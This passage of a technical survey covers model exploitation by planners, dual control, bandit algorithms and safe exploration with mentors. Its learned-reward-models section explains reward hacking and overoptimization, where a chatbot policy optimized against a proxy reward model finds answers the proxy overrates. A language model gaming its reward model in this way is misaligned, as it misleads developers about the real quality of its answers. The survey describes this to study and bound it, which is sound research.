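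False predictions of safety can mislead a planner too. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimizers seek out inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. A planner that has only logged data cannot correct such predictions by trying the actions. In two simulated navigation tasks, Younger tested a planner that improves a single plan through small changes and enforces safety only inside the model. It was much less safe when it started from its own previous plan than when a sampling planner could supply a better start. The comparison does not show whether the planner exploited the model's errors or simply failed to find a safe plan, because a method that makes small changes depends heavily on where it starts.

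Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, tested how latent world models rank similar actions. These models predict the next state as a compressed code instead of an image. For 10,000 recorded steps in each of four simulated environments, the researchers kept the starting state and recorded outcome fixed and moved the action slightly in the direction that brought the model's prediction closer to that outcome. The model often gave the altered action a lower prediction error than the action that had produced the outcome. When the researchers ran 1,000 of these altered actions per setting in the simulator, the actions missed the recorded outcome on average.

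If the recorded outcome were the goal, a planner would prefer the altered action and do worse. A simple search can find this kind of reversed ranking, which the exploitability theorem did not provide. The result means little when the change to the action is very small, because almost any model with some remaining error has a nearby action that lowers that error. Wang and colleagues concede that this may explain the small-change cases, but in several settings they also found substantial rates of such actions at the largest change they tried. The test doesn't measure how often a planner searching for its own goals picks such an action.

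Their remedy gives indirect evidence that the reversals matter. They added a training penalty for preferring the altered actions, and planning success rose in all twelve comparisons with two existing methods. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points, with the largest in a navigation task where success rose from 82.0% to 95.8%. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because they adjusted the penalty's settings separately for each environment.

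The same experiments show that a model with low prediction error can still plan badly. A model trained only to predict its own codes can reach zero error by giving every image the same code. Models trained this way solved 2% of the tasks in an environment where random actions solved 3%.

### Repairing the model from preferences

The usual defence against exploitation is to keep the policy away from uncertain regions, as the methods MOPO and MOReL do. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose correcting the model instead. Their method shows a judge two imagined trajectories and asks which is more physically realistic. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to trajectory A, training fits the model to the answers through

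probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

A judge's choice between trajectories can depend on how the question is worded. In a maze, a trajectory that cuts through a wall may reach the exit in three steps instead of seven. A judge asked about realism would reject it, but a judge asked which trajectory does the task better might choose it and reinforce the error.

RENEW trains several models and selects questions about situations where they disagree. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for questions about random situations. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model's accuracy, while random questions reduced it.

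Training a model from scratch on preferences took about a million answers to match the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions. Those answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, whereas people would make mistakes and might miss subtle errors. The experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner exploited its errors less. A maze model that is 97.2% accurate may still contain a false gap in a wall, and a thorough search could find even a single gap and plan a route through it.

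### Learned reward models

A planner can also have a faulty measure of success. To train a chatbot, developers commonly collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the chatbot's policy to score well on that model. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as the same reversed ranking, but with two reward functions in place of two transition models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation.

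Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how the problem develops as optimization continues, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold reward first rose, then levelled off or fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model and in systems that generate several answers and return the highest-scoring one.

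The usual measure of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between the new policy and the original one, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's choices. When the robot switched completely to the lift, K was log 20, or about 3. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose roughly with √K before it declined.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then

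average gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

A divergence of 3 allows a gain of at most about 2.4σ, however much data there is. The second term limits the gain that the data can support. Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If every answer suits only one prompt, p is 0.001 and the second term is log 601, or about 6.4. Raising K beyond 6.4 does not raise the bound, and doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7. The limit grows slowly for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

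In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a curve of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The bound explains why gains stop, but not why they sometimes reverse. Gains reverse only if the policy finds answers that the proxy overrates.

Reward models also lack a safeguard that some planners have. A robot that replans measures its actual position after each move. A chatbot in use gets no comparable measurement of the true reward of its answers unless people keep judging them, so its developers have to decide in advance how far to optimize it against the reward model.

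## Control: actions that change what the controller will know

The planners in the last section searched a model that stayed fixed during the search. A controller that learns as it runs also has to consider how its inputs affect how quickly its model improves. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in papers from 1960–61. An input steers the system, and the response shows the controller how the system works, but informative inputs are often bad for steering.

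### A robot with a new steering unit

Suppose a technician has replaced the hospital robot's steering unit and may have wired it backwards. The robot should follow a line on the floor, and x is its position to the right of the line. A steering command u changes the position to

x′ = x + b·u + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The robot does not know b. Its belief is a normal distribution with mean m = 0.5 and variance v = 1, which leaves a 31% chance that b is negative. It is at x = 1 and wants the expected value of x′² to be small. Engineers call this system an integrator with unknown gain, the subject of Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*. Before adding 1 for the noise, the expected squared position is

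(x + m·u)² + v·u².

The second term comes from uncertainty about b. Certainty equivalence means acting as if the current estimate were correct. Here it gives u = −x/m = −2, which makes the first term zero and the second term 4. If the robot did nothing, the total would be 1.

The cautious rule minimizes the whole expression, which gives u = −m·x/(m² + v) = −0.4 and a total of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

After the move, the robot compares its new position with its prediction and updates its belief about b. The variance falls to v/(1 + v·u²), so the robot learns more from a large command than from a small one.

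| First command | Expected squared position before noise | Variance of b afterwards | Expected total over two steps, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 1 | 1 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 (cautious) | 0.8 | 0.86 | 4.38 |
| −0.67 (best over two steps) | 0.89 | 0.69 | 4.28 |
| −2 (certainty equivalence) | 4 | 0.2 | 6.97 |

The first two rules differ sharply in how predictable they leave the next position. Its variance is 1 + v·u², so larger commands have less predictable results. The variance is 5 under the certainty-equivalent command and 1.16 under the cautious one. If the estimate of b were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the certainty-equivalent command would be −10, with a variance of 101. The cautious command would be about −0.1.

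Certainty equivalence drifts here because it divides by an uncertain number. The cautious rule avoids commands with unpredictable effects without needing the explicit penalty used in pessimistic methods, because uncertainty about b already raises the expected cost. Both behaviors can occur even when the controller's beliefs are well calibrated.

### Probing, and caution that stops learning

Both rules learn from whatever data arrive, but neither chooses a command in order to learn. Bar-Shalom and Tse call such policies passively adaptive in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (1974). An actively adaptive policy also accounts for the observations it will make later.

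The last column of the table shows the difference this makes when the robot steers twice and uses the cautious rule for the second command. That rule is optimal for a final command because the robot will have no later chance to use what it learns. The best first command is about −0.67. Compared with the cautious command, it raises the expected cost of the first step by 0.09 and lowers that of the second by 0.19.

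Engineers call this deliberate extra effort probing. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) describes how an optimal policy chooses an input partly for the data it would produce. In the steering example, probing lowers the two-step total by only about 2%. The robot learns the most from the certainty-equivalent command, but that command makes the two-step total far too high. Probing should help more when the robot has many steps left to use what it learns.

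Caution can also stop learning almost completely. Suppose the variance of b is 100. The cautious command is then about −0.005, and the variance falls only to 99.75. The robot is so uncertain about b that it barely steers, so it learns little about b and stays cautious. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) describes this as the "turn-off phenomenon", in which the controller never learns or acts.

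With a finite variance, the stall can end, because the cautious command is proportional to x and grows as noise carries the robot away from the line. At x = 20 the command is about −0.1, which is enough to halve the variance. Noise alone would take about 400 steps to carry the robot that far. But if the mean of b is exactly zero, the cautious command is zero at every distance and the robot never learns anything about b.

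### When a controller can ignore its uncertainty

The dual effect is an input's influence on the controller's later uncertainty, measured here by the variance of the estimation error.

Many systems have no dual effect. Suppose the robot knows that b = 1 but sees its position only through a sensor with noise of variance 1. Its uncertainty about its position settles at a variance of 0.62 whether it swerves or stands still. The expected squared position is the square of the estimate plus this variance. The robot can't change the variance, so it may as well steer as if the estimate were exact.

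Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem states that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no dual effect on the error variance. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" part and gave a counterexample. Certainty equivalence is still always optimal when the control has no dual effect, but it can also be optimal when the control does affect the estimation error.

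Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, show how this can happen in a single decision. Their controller estimates an unknown parameter from observations of that parameter multiplied by the input, plus noise. If the estimate has mean m and variance P, suppose that the cost of everything still to come is

m² + λP.

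An input that lowers the variance by 0.3 also makes the mean move unpredictably, which raises the average of m² by 0.3. If λ = 1, the two changes cancel and the controller gains nothing by learning, but it does gain if λ is greater than 1.

More generally, under some smoothness conditions, they prove that the input's effect on information makes no difference exactly when the future cost equals the average cost the controller would face if someone told it the parameter now, meaning that knowing the parameter would not lower the average future cost. The result covers one step with a freely chosen future cost. It does not show that certainty equivalence is optimal throughout any particular control problem.

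### Why exact dual control is out of reach

In principle, the controller can treat its own belief as part of the state. The steering robot would then plan over its position together with the mean and variance of b. To evaluate each possible command, it would average the results over every position it might reach, assuming that it updates its belief and chooses the best command at each later step.

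The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Klenske and Hennig explain that even with two steps, the second command is a complicated ratio of polynomials in the first command, the unknown b and the noise. Its expected cost has no closed formula, and the polynomials get longer with every further step. Larger systems also need more numbers to describe the belief. A linear system with six state variables and three inputs has 54 unknown coefficients, and storing their means, variances and covariances takes 1,539 numbers.

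Engineers therefore use approximations. *Sequential learning and control* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) divides them into implicit methods, which approximate the full calculation, and explicit methods, which add a probing signal.

Tse and Bar-Shalom's 1973 method is implicit. It first plans a path as if the estimates were exact. It then uses a quadratic function to approximate the future cost around that path, including the cost of uncertainty. It repeats both steps for different values of the current input and chooses the value with the lowest cost. Klenske and Hennig extended the method to more flexible learned models, including small neural networks.

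A controller can also learn an approximate solution in advance. Cervin (1998) did this in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* for an integrator whose gain changes over time. The resulting controller performed much better than either a certainty-equivalence controller or a cautious one.

### When random noise is enough

The simplest probing signal is random noise added to the certainty-equivalent input. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies this method in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard test problem. The system follows x′ = Ax + Bu + noise with unknown matrices A and B, the controller measures the state exactly, and costs are quadratic.

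A controller that never deviates from its policy may never identify the system. Suppose a robot's next position is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x is its current position and u is its command, and it always uses u = −x. Its next position is then 0.5x plus noise whether A = 1 and B = 0.5 or A = 1.5 and B = 1. The two systems need different controllers, but the robot can't distinguish them however much data it collects under this policy. It could distinguish them by adding random variation to its commands.

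A rough calculation shows how much noise to add. Noise of variance s causes a performance loss proportional to s on every step. After t steps, the squared error in the estimates is proportional to 1/(s·t), and Simchowitz and Foster prove that using slightly wrong estimates causes an additional loss at most proportional to that squared error. Setting s = 1/√t balances the two losses. Both then shrink as 1/√t, and over T steps they add up to a multiple of √T.

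This total is the regret, the extra cost compared with the best linear controller for the true system. It grows about tenfold when T grows a hundredfold. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Exploring with simple noise also gives regret the best possible dependence on the number of states and inputs, apart from logarithmic factors.

The result depends on the special structure of linear control. In general problems with discrete states, the same kind of exploration can take time that grows exponentially with the horizon, and in bandit problems it gives a worse rate than the best methods. The bound on extra cost also applies only once the estimates are close to the truth, and they were not yet close when the steering robot chose −2.

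Performance can also improve in practice without a better growth rate. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues probe the system with a sum of sine waves, choosing the waves' strength to reduce the uncertainty that matters for later control. In a simulated example of a "hard to learn" system, this had benefits over random exploration.

### Inputs that switch the sensor on

In the regulator problem, the controller's actions don't affect how well it can observe the state. But with some sensors, the information the controller gets depends on its actions. For example, a robot that estimates distance from how a single camera's image shifts gets little information about distance while it stands still.

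In the simplest version, the sensor reading is c·u·x plus noise, where u is the input and x is the state, so a zero input leaves only noise. Engineers call such observations bilinear. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that the usual design, with a separate estimator and controller, is not optimal for these systems. The best input isn't even a linear function of the estimated state.

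In *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026) use a form of model predictive control that plans over the estimated state and its error variance together. For planning, they assume future readings will match the predictions, so the estimate follows a known path while the variance changes with the planned inputs. The controller minimizes an objective that includes the variance and replans after every real reading.

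They tested this in ten trials of 300 steps on two simulated systems that can sense almost nothing when the input is zero. Compared with the usual design, the planner reduced the total penalty on inputs and state errors by 16.9% on a randomly generated system and by 38.8% on a set of three simple moving bodies. On the moving bodies, the penalty on inputs was nearly three times as high (146 against 54), but the penalty on state errors fell from 876 to 423.

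The planner favors inputs that lead to better readings because of its approximation. For any fixed sequence of inputs, better readings do not change the expected squared state, because they lower the variance and increase the movement of the estimate by equal amounts. The same cancellation occurs in Wang and colleagues' example with λ = 1. The planner counts only the fall in variance, because its approximation keeps the estimate on its predicted path. In effect, this assumes that later inputs will correct any error the readings reveal, with no added penalty.

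That assumption is less realistic when inputs are heavily penalized, and the experiments showed smaller gains in that case. Gains also shrank when the sensor worked well without any input and when the system was more stable. The method takes far more computing time than the usual design and has no guarantee of stability.

*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines when probing gives an advantage that keeps growing with time. It compares certainty equivalence and probing with an open-loop policy, which fixes all its inputs beforehand and ignores the readings. The system has one state variable, and the controller knows all its coefficients.

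A certainty-equivalent controller acted too aggressively in the steering example, but here it can act too cautiously. When the estimated state is near zero, the controller applies almost no input and gets almost no information, so the estimate stays near zero. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, the controller never acts and never learns where the system is. Its stated variance remains correct throughout, so good calibration does not solve this problem.

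The quantity q measures how strongly information from certainty-equivalent inputs feeds back into the estimate. The state shrinks by a factor A each step without control and by a factor D with ideal control. Near zero, each step multiplies the average squared estimate by about D² + q. With A = 0.9, D = 0.5 and q = 0.4, that factor is 0.65, so about 1% of the average squared estimate is left after ten steps.

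The probing policy adds a fixed input when the estimate is small, the uncertainty is near its maximum and there has been no recent probe. For a system with these values of A and D and equal weights on squared states and inputs, the theorems give the following results:

- If q is below 0.07, no policy can beat open-loop control by more than a fixed total amount, however long it runs.
- If q is between 0.13 and 0.75, a suitable probing policy gains an advantage that grows in proportion to time, while the advantage of certainty equivalence stays bounded.
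- If q is above 3.3 and the initial estimate is not zero, certainty equivalence also gains an advantage that grows in proportion to time.

The theorems do not establish how well certainty equivalence performs between 0.75 and 3.3. In simulations, its advantage began near the upper threshold, and for large q it performed about as well as probing. When q was small, the harm from probing outweighed the benefit of the information it provided.

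### Curiosity in active inference

Active inference, an approach with roots in neuroscience, makes information gathering part of an agent's objective. The agent chooses actions that minimize expected free energy, which is

−(expected information gain) − (expected preference for the resulting observations).

The first term is meant to make the agent seek information, but Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved in earlier work that it has no such effect in linear systems with fixed Gaussian noise and inputs that add to the state. The control has no dual effect in these systems. Every action gives the same expected information gain, so the term cannot influence which one the agent chooses.

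Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows that a small change restores the motive. The sensor's noise now depends on the state, as when a sign is easier to read from nearby. In a one-dimensional example, the noise variance is 1 + x² and the agent's predicted state has a variance of 2. The information gain is

½ ln(1 + 2 / noise variance).

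Staying at x = 0 gives a noise variance of 1 and an information gain of 0.55 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Moving to x = 2 gives a noise variance of 5 and a gain of 0.17 nats. Corva proves the result for an agent that approximates its belief by a normal distribution, but leaves open whether the exact belief has a dual effect in the classical sense.

A dual controller needs no separate curiosity term, because it values information for how much it will improve later control. A curiosity term also rewards information that the agent has no use for. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a maze to illustrate that even useful information has no value to a planner that cannot plan to respond to it.

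The maze has five ordinary positions, and one of two possible goals is correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 for ending at the correct goal, −1 for ending at any other ordinary position and 0.33 for settling in a safe area. It can visit a cue that reveals the goal, but then restarts from a random position. If it fixed its later moves in advance, it has a one-in-five chance of ending at the correct goal and an expected reward of −0.6. An agent that chooses its moves after seeing the cue and its new position can get a reward of 1.

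In the experiments, methods without an information term did not seek the cue, and methods that planned fixed sequences could not use it reliably. Methods with both an information term and plans that branched on future states solved the maze. Replanning after each real observation does not fully replace branching, because a planner that considers only fixed sequences still undervalues the cue when deciding whether to visit it.

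## Bandits: trying uncertain options to learn about them

A bandit problem is dual control without a changing state. An agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, and each action earns a random reward with a fixed average. The agent sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and researchers call the actions arms. The hospital robot faces a bandit problem if it makes the same delivery every hour, picks a route each time and records whether it arrived on time. A later section describes bandit tasks that researchers set for language models.

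### Regret and upper confidence bounds

Regret is the reward an agent can expect to lose by not always taking the best action. If action i earns Δᵢ less per trial than the best action, and the agent takes it Tᵢ times in n trials, then

regret after n trials = Σᵢ Δᵢ × (expected value of Tᵢ).

Suppose the corridor is on time for 92% of trips and the lift for 52%, so Δ is 0.4 for the lift. A robot that chooses by coin toss takes the lift about 5,000 times in 10,000 trips, for a regret of about 2,000 extra late deliveries. Its regret grows in proportion to n because it never improves. If regret is "sublinear", meaning it grows more slowly than n, the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that works well whatever the averages are must have regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

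Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule with logarithmic regret, called UCB1. It tries every action once and then always takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here t is the number of trials so far and nᵢ is the number that used action i. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries action i and grows slowly while the agent tries others.

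In the engineers' 1,000 test trips, the robot took the corridor 950 times and the lift 50 times. The corridor's score is 0.92 + 0.121 = 1.041 and the lift's is 0.52 + 0.526 = 1.046, so UCB1 picks the lift for the next trip. If that trip is late, the lift's score drops to 1.030 and the robot goes back to the corridor. If it is on time, the score rises to 1.050 and the robot takes the lift again.

UCB1 keeps regret low because repeated trials of an overrated action remove the uncertainty that made it attractive. When UCB1 picks the lift, at least one of three things must be true: the corridor's average is too low by at least its bonus, the lift's average is too high by at least its bonus, or the lift's bonus is more than half of Δ. Auer and colleagues show that the first two are so rare that they add only a handful of trips, however long the robot runs. The third becomes impossible once the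 robot has taken the lift 8 ln n / Δ² times. Together, these limits allow at most about 465 lift trips in 10,000 and 695 in a million.

An algorithm can also achieve logarithmic regret without optimism. An ε-greedy rule picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average reward. Its regret is linear if ε is constant, but Auer and colleagues prove that it is logarithmic if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their simulations, the version with shrinking ε almost always did best when well tuned. But it got worse quickly when the tuning was off, and no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven test problems.

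### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for clinical trials in 1933. At each step, the agent draws an average reward for every action from its posterior, takes the action with the highest draw, and updates the posterior with the result. The probability that the agent picks an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three actions. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000 and the third twice in five. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the best estimate, will probably choose the first forever. Thompson sampling chooses the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never. When an ε-greedy agent deviated from the first action, it would choose the second half the time,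 even though the second is almost certainly not the best. UCB1 would choose the third next, because its exploration bonus of 1.74 far outweighs the difference in averages.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that regret with N actions and T trials grows at most in proportion to √(NT ln T), so the average loss per trial again goes to zero.

### Deliberate drift in the ten-route example

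In the earlier example, the robot's estimates were precise for nine routes and uncertain for the tenth. An optimistic version of the Bayesian rule ranks the routes by posterior mean plus two posterior standard deviations. That adds 0.89 minutes to the tenth route's score and 0.20 to each of the others.

| Rule for the next trip | How often it picks the poorly known route | Average true value of the chosen route (minutes saved) |
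|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 26% | 0.64 |
| Highest posterior mean | 2% | 0.73 |
| Thompson sampling | 10% | 0.68 |
| Posterior mean plus two standard deviations | 48% | 0.52 |

The optimistic rule drifts the most, since it picks the poorly known route almost five times as often as the 10% expected from random choice. Thompson sampling explores without drifting on average. All ten routes come from the same distribution, so each has a 10% chance of being the best, and Thompson sampling picks each one 10% of the time on average if its prior and error sizes are right.

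Optimism adds about 0.2 minutes to this trip compared with ranking by posterior mean, but it gives the robot information about the route. If each trip measures the route's value with an error of standard deviation 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.45 after one trip, 0.27 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. By then the robot knows the tenth route as well as the others, so optimism no longer favors it.

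Suppose the poorly known route has a posterior mean of 0 and a score of 0.89, while the best other route has a posterior mean of 0.6 and a score of 0.80. The robot takes the poorly known route. If its posterior mean stays at 0, two more trips are enough to bring its score below 0.80. If the route really saves a minute, nine more trips would typically raise its posterior mean to 0.64 and its score to 1.18, and the robot would keep using it.

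Updating on outcomes corrects overrated estimates, even without the bonus. A robot that ranks routes by raw estimates also learns that a route is overrated if it drives the route and updates the estimate. Drift persists when the model isn't updated on outcomes, as when the engineers freeze the robot's model before release, or when developers optimize a chatbot against a fixed reward model. Adding optimism to a frozen model makes things worse, because the 0.89-minute bonus never shrinks and the robot repeats its first choice indefinitely. The bonus must also measure only epistemic uncertainty, or the robot would keep choosing routes with large random delays.

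### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

An agent tests its overestimates by acting on them, but it tends to avoid the options it underestimates, so it may not discover those mistakes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They argue that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and new ones. An organisation can therefore seem averse to risk even if nobody in it dislikes risk. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

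A greedy agent can abandon the best action for good after one bad draw. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes the classic case, in which the agent tries each action once, the best one fails and another succeeds. The best action's average is then zero and the other's always stays above zero, so the agent never tries the best action again. For the corridor and the lift, the chance of this is 0.08 × 0.52, or about 4%. This alone gives a greedy robot a regret of about 166 late deliveries over 10,000 trips and about 16,600 over a million. For the same numbers of trips, UCB1's regret is at most 186 and 278.

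On these figures, then, exploration isn't clearly better over 10,000 trips. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that continued exploration has its own drawback, so over a limited period it can be better to stay greedy but require more evidence before abandoning an action.

Greedy choice can also succeed if the agent knows enough about how the rewards of different actions are related. If the robot knows that one of its routes is on time at least 90% of the time, it can infer from a long run at 52% that the lift is not the best route. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* proves that this kind of knowledge determines whether greedy choice succeeds. Greedy choice fails when there is a decoy, an alternative explanation of the rewards under which an inferior action would be the best one and would have exactly the same average reward as it has now.

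The bias can appear even if the agent never abandons an option. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two samples, the learner takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 then shrinks to 1/6 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 59% of them are below zero.

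A Bayesian learner with a correct prior has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most such learners end up with estimates below the prior mean if they sample an option more after good results. The average stays unbiased because a minority find that the option is very good.

### Which way the bias goes

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that under greedy choice, ε-greedy choice and a relative of UCB1 called lil' UCB, an action's observed average reward after a fixed number of trials is, on average, lower than its true average reward. They extended the result to Thompson sampling. Their smallest example has two actions and three trials. Suppose routes A and B each have a 50% chance of being on time. The robot tries each once, then repeats the one that did better, or A if they tie.

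| First two trips | Third trip | Expected final average, A | Expected final average, B | Expected value of the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both late | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both on time | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A on time, B late | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A late, B on time | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

The true figure is 0.5, so the average for either route, if chosen in advance, is biased down by 1/16. But if the engineers report whichever route has the higher average, the optimizer's curse applies and their figure is biased up by 3/16.

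Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate these effects. Sampling an action more often after good results pushes its average down, while stopping the experiment early after good results, or choosing which action to report because of them, pushes it up. For a fixed action, the bias is

−(covariance of its average and its number of trials) / (expected number of trials).

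For route A, the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of trials is 1.75, which gives −1/16 again. A stopping rule can bias the average more. If the engineers test a route that is on time for half of its trips and stop after the first on-time trip, the expected recorded average is 0.69.

When all three effects are present, the direction of the bias depends on the algorithm. Shin and colleagues prove that the sample average of the action lil' UCB reports as best is always too high in expectation. An engineer who relied only on the negative-bias result might wrongly treat that average as a conservative estimate.

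How long the bias lasts also depends on the rule for choosing actions. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias for the best action soon vanished under lil' UCB but levelled off under greedy choice. Inferior actions could stay underrated under both rules. So an agent that has learned for a long time may predict the results of its usual actions well but still be wrong about the ones it dropped.

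### What the guarantees assume

UCB1's guarantee requires that rewards stay within a known range and that each action's average reward does not depend on what happened before. The second condition fails in the waiting room, because children learn from the robot's trips to stand in its way.

Thompson sampling also needs a posterior built on a suitable model. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter choosing among routes whose delays rise and fall together. Thompson sampling did substantially worse when it treated the delays as independent than when it modelled their correlation.

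A wrong model matters more when a mistake can cause a large loss. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on two actions, one of which occasionally causes a loss 1,000 times as large as the reward for a success. Bayesian agents with a badly wrong model at first assumed that the world was mostly safe and kept choosing the risky action. Thompson sampling reduced their regret only slightly. The proposed infra-Bayesian agents keep considering the dangerous hypothesis without giving it a single probability, but they had much higher regret than the ordinary agents when the world was fairly safe.

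### Mistakes that cannot be undone

UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so if one of the robot's routes is a staircase, the robot will drive down it during this first round. Sublinear regret doesn't rule out disasters either. A robot that crashes 100 times in its first 10,000 trips and 1,000 times in its first million has a crash rate that is falling toward zero, but it can only make that many trips if someone repairs it after each crash.

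*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how serious the problem is. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop this assumption and consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation. This is a weak standard, since even an agent stuck at the bottom of a staircase meets it if nothing it does there can change its reward.

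Even so, being asymptotically optimal is dangerous. Suppose the agent tries the stairs ten times and never again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after an eleventh attempt. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying the stairs for as long as it keeps encountering them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

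The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, the agent will either be destroyed or lose every means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that couldn't harm itself could do very little. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs can escape this result, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. It may then never find the best action, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

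Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, including one that used Thompson sampling. If the mentor is safe, the exploration is safe too, but Mentee could still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believed was best.

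Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers agents with no mentor, which can protect themselves only by declining to act when the risk is too great.

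*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the mentor result to agents that must also earn reward, but learning can be very slow. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the paper's bound on regret over T steps grows roughly as T^0.95, so running the agent a hundred times longer lowers the bound on average regret by only about 19%.

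## Active learning: choosing which data to collect

Unlike a bandit agent, which has to earn reward while it learns, an active learner only has to end up with an accurate model. It has many inputs whose outcomes it doesn't know, and obtaining each outcome, or label, takes resources, such as an hour of computation. So it chooses which labels to collect.

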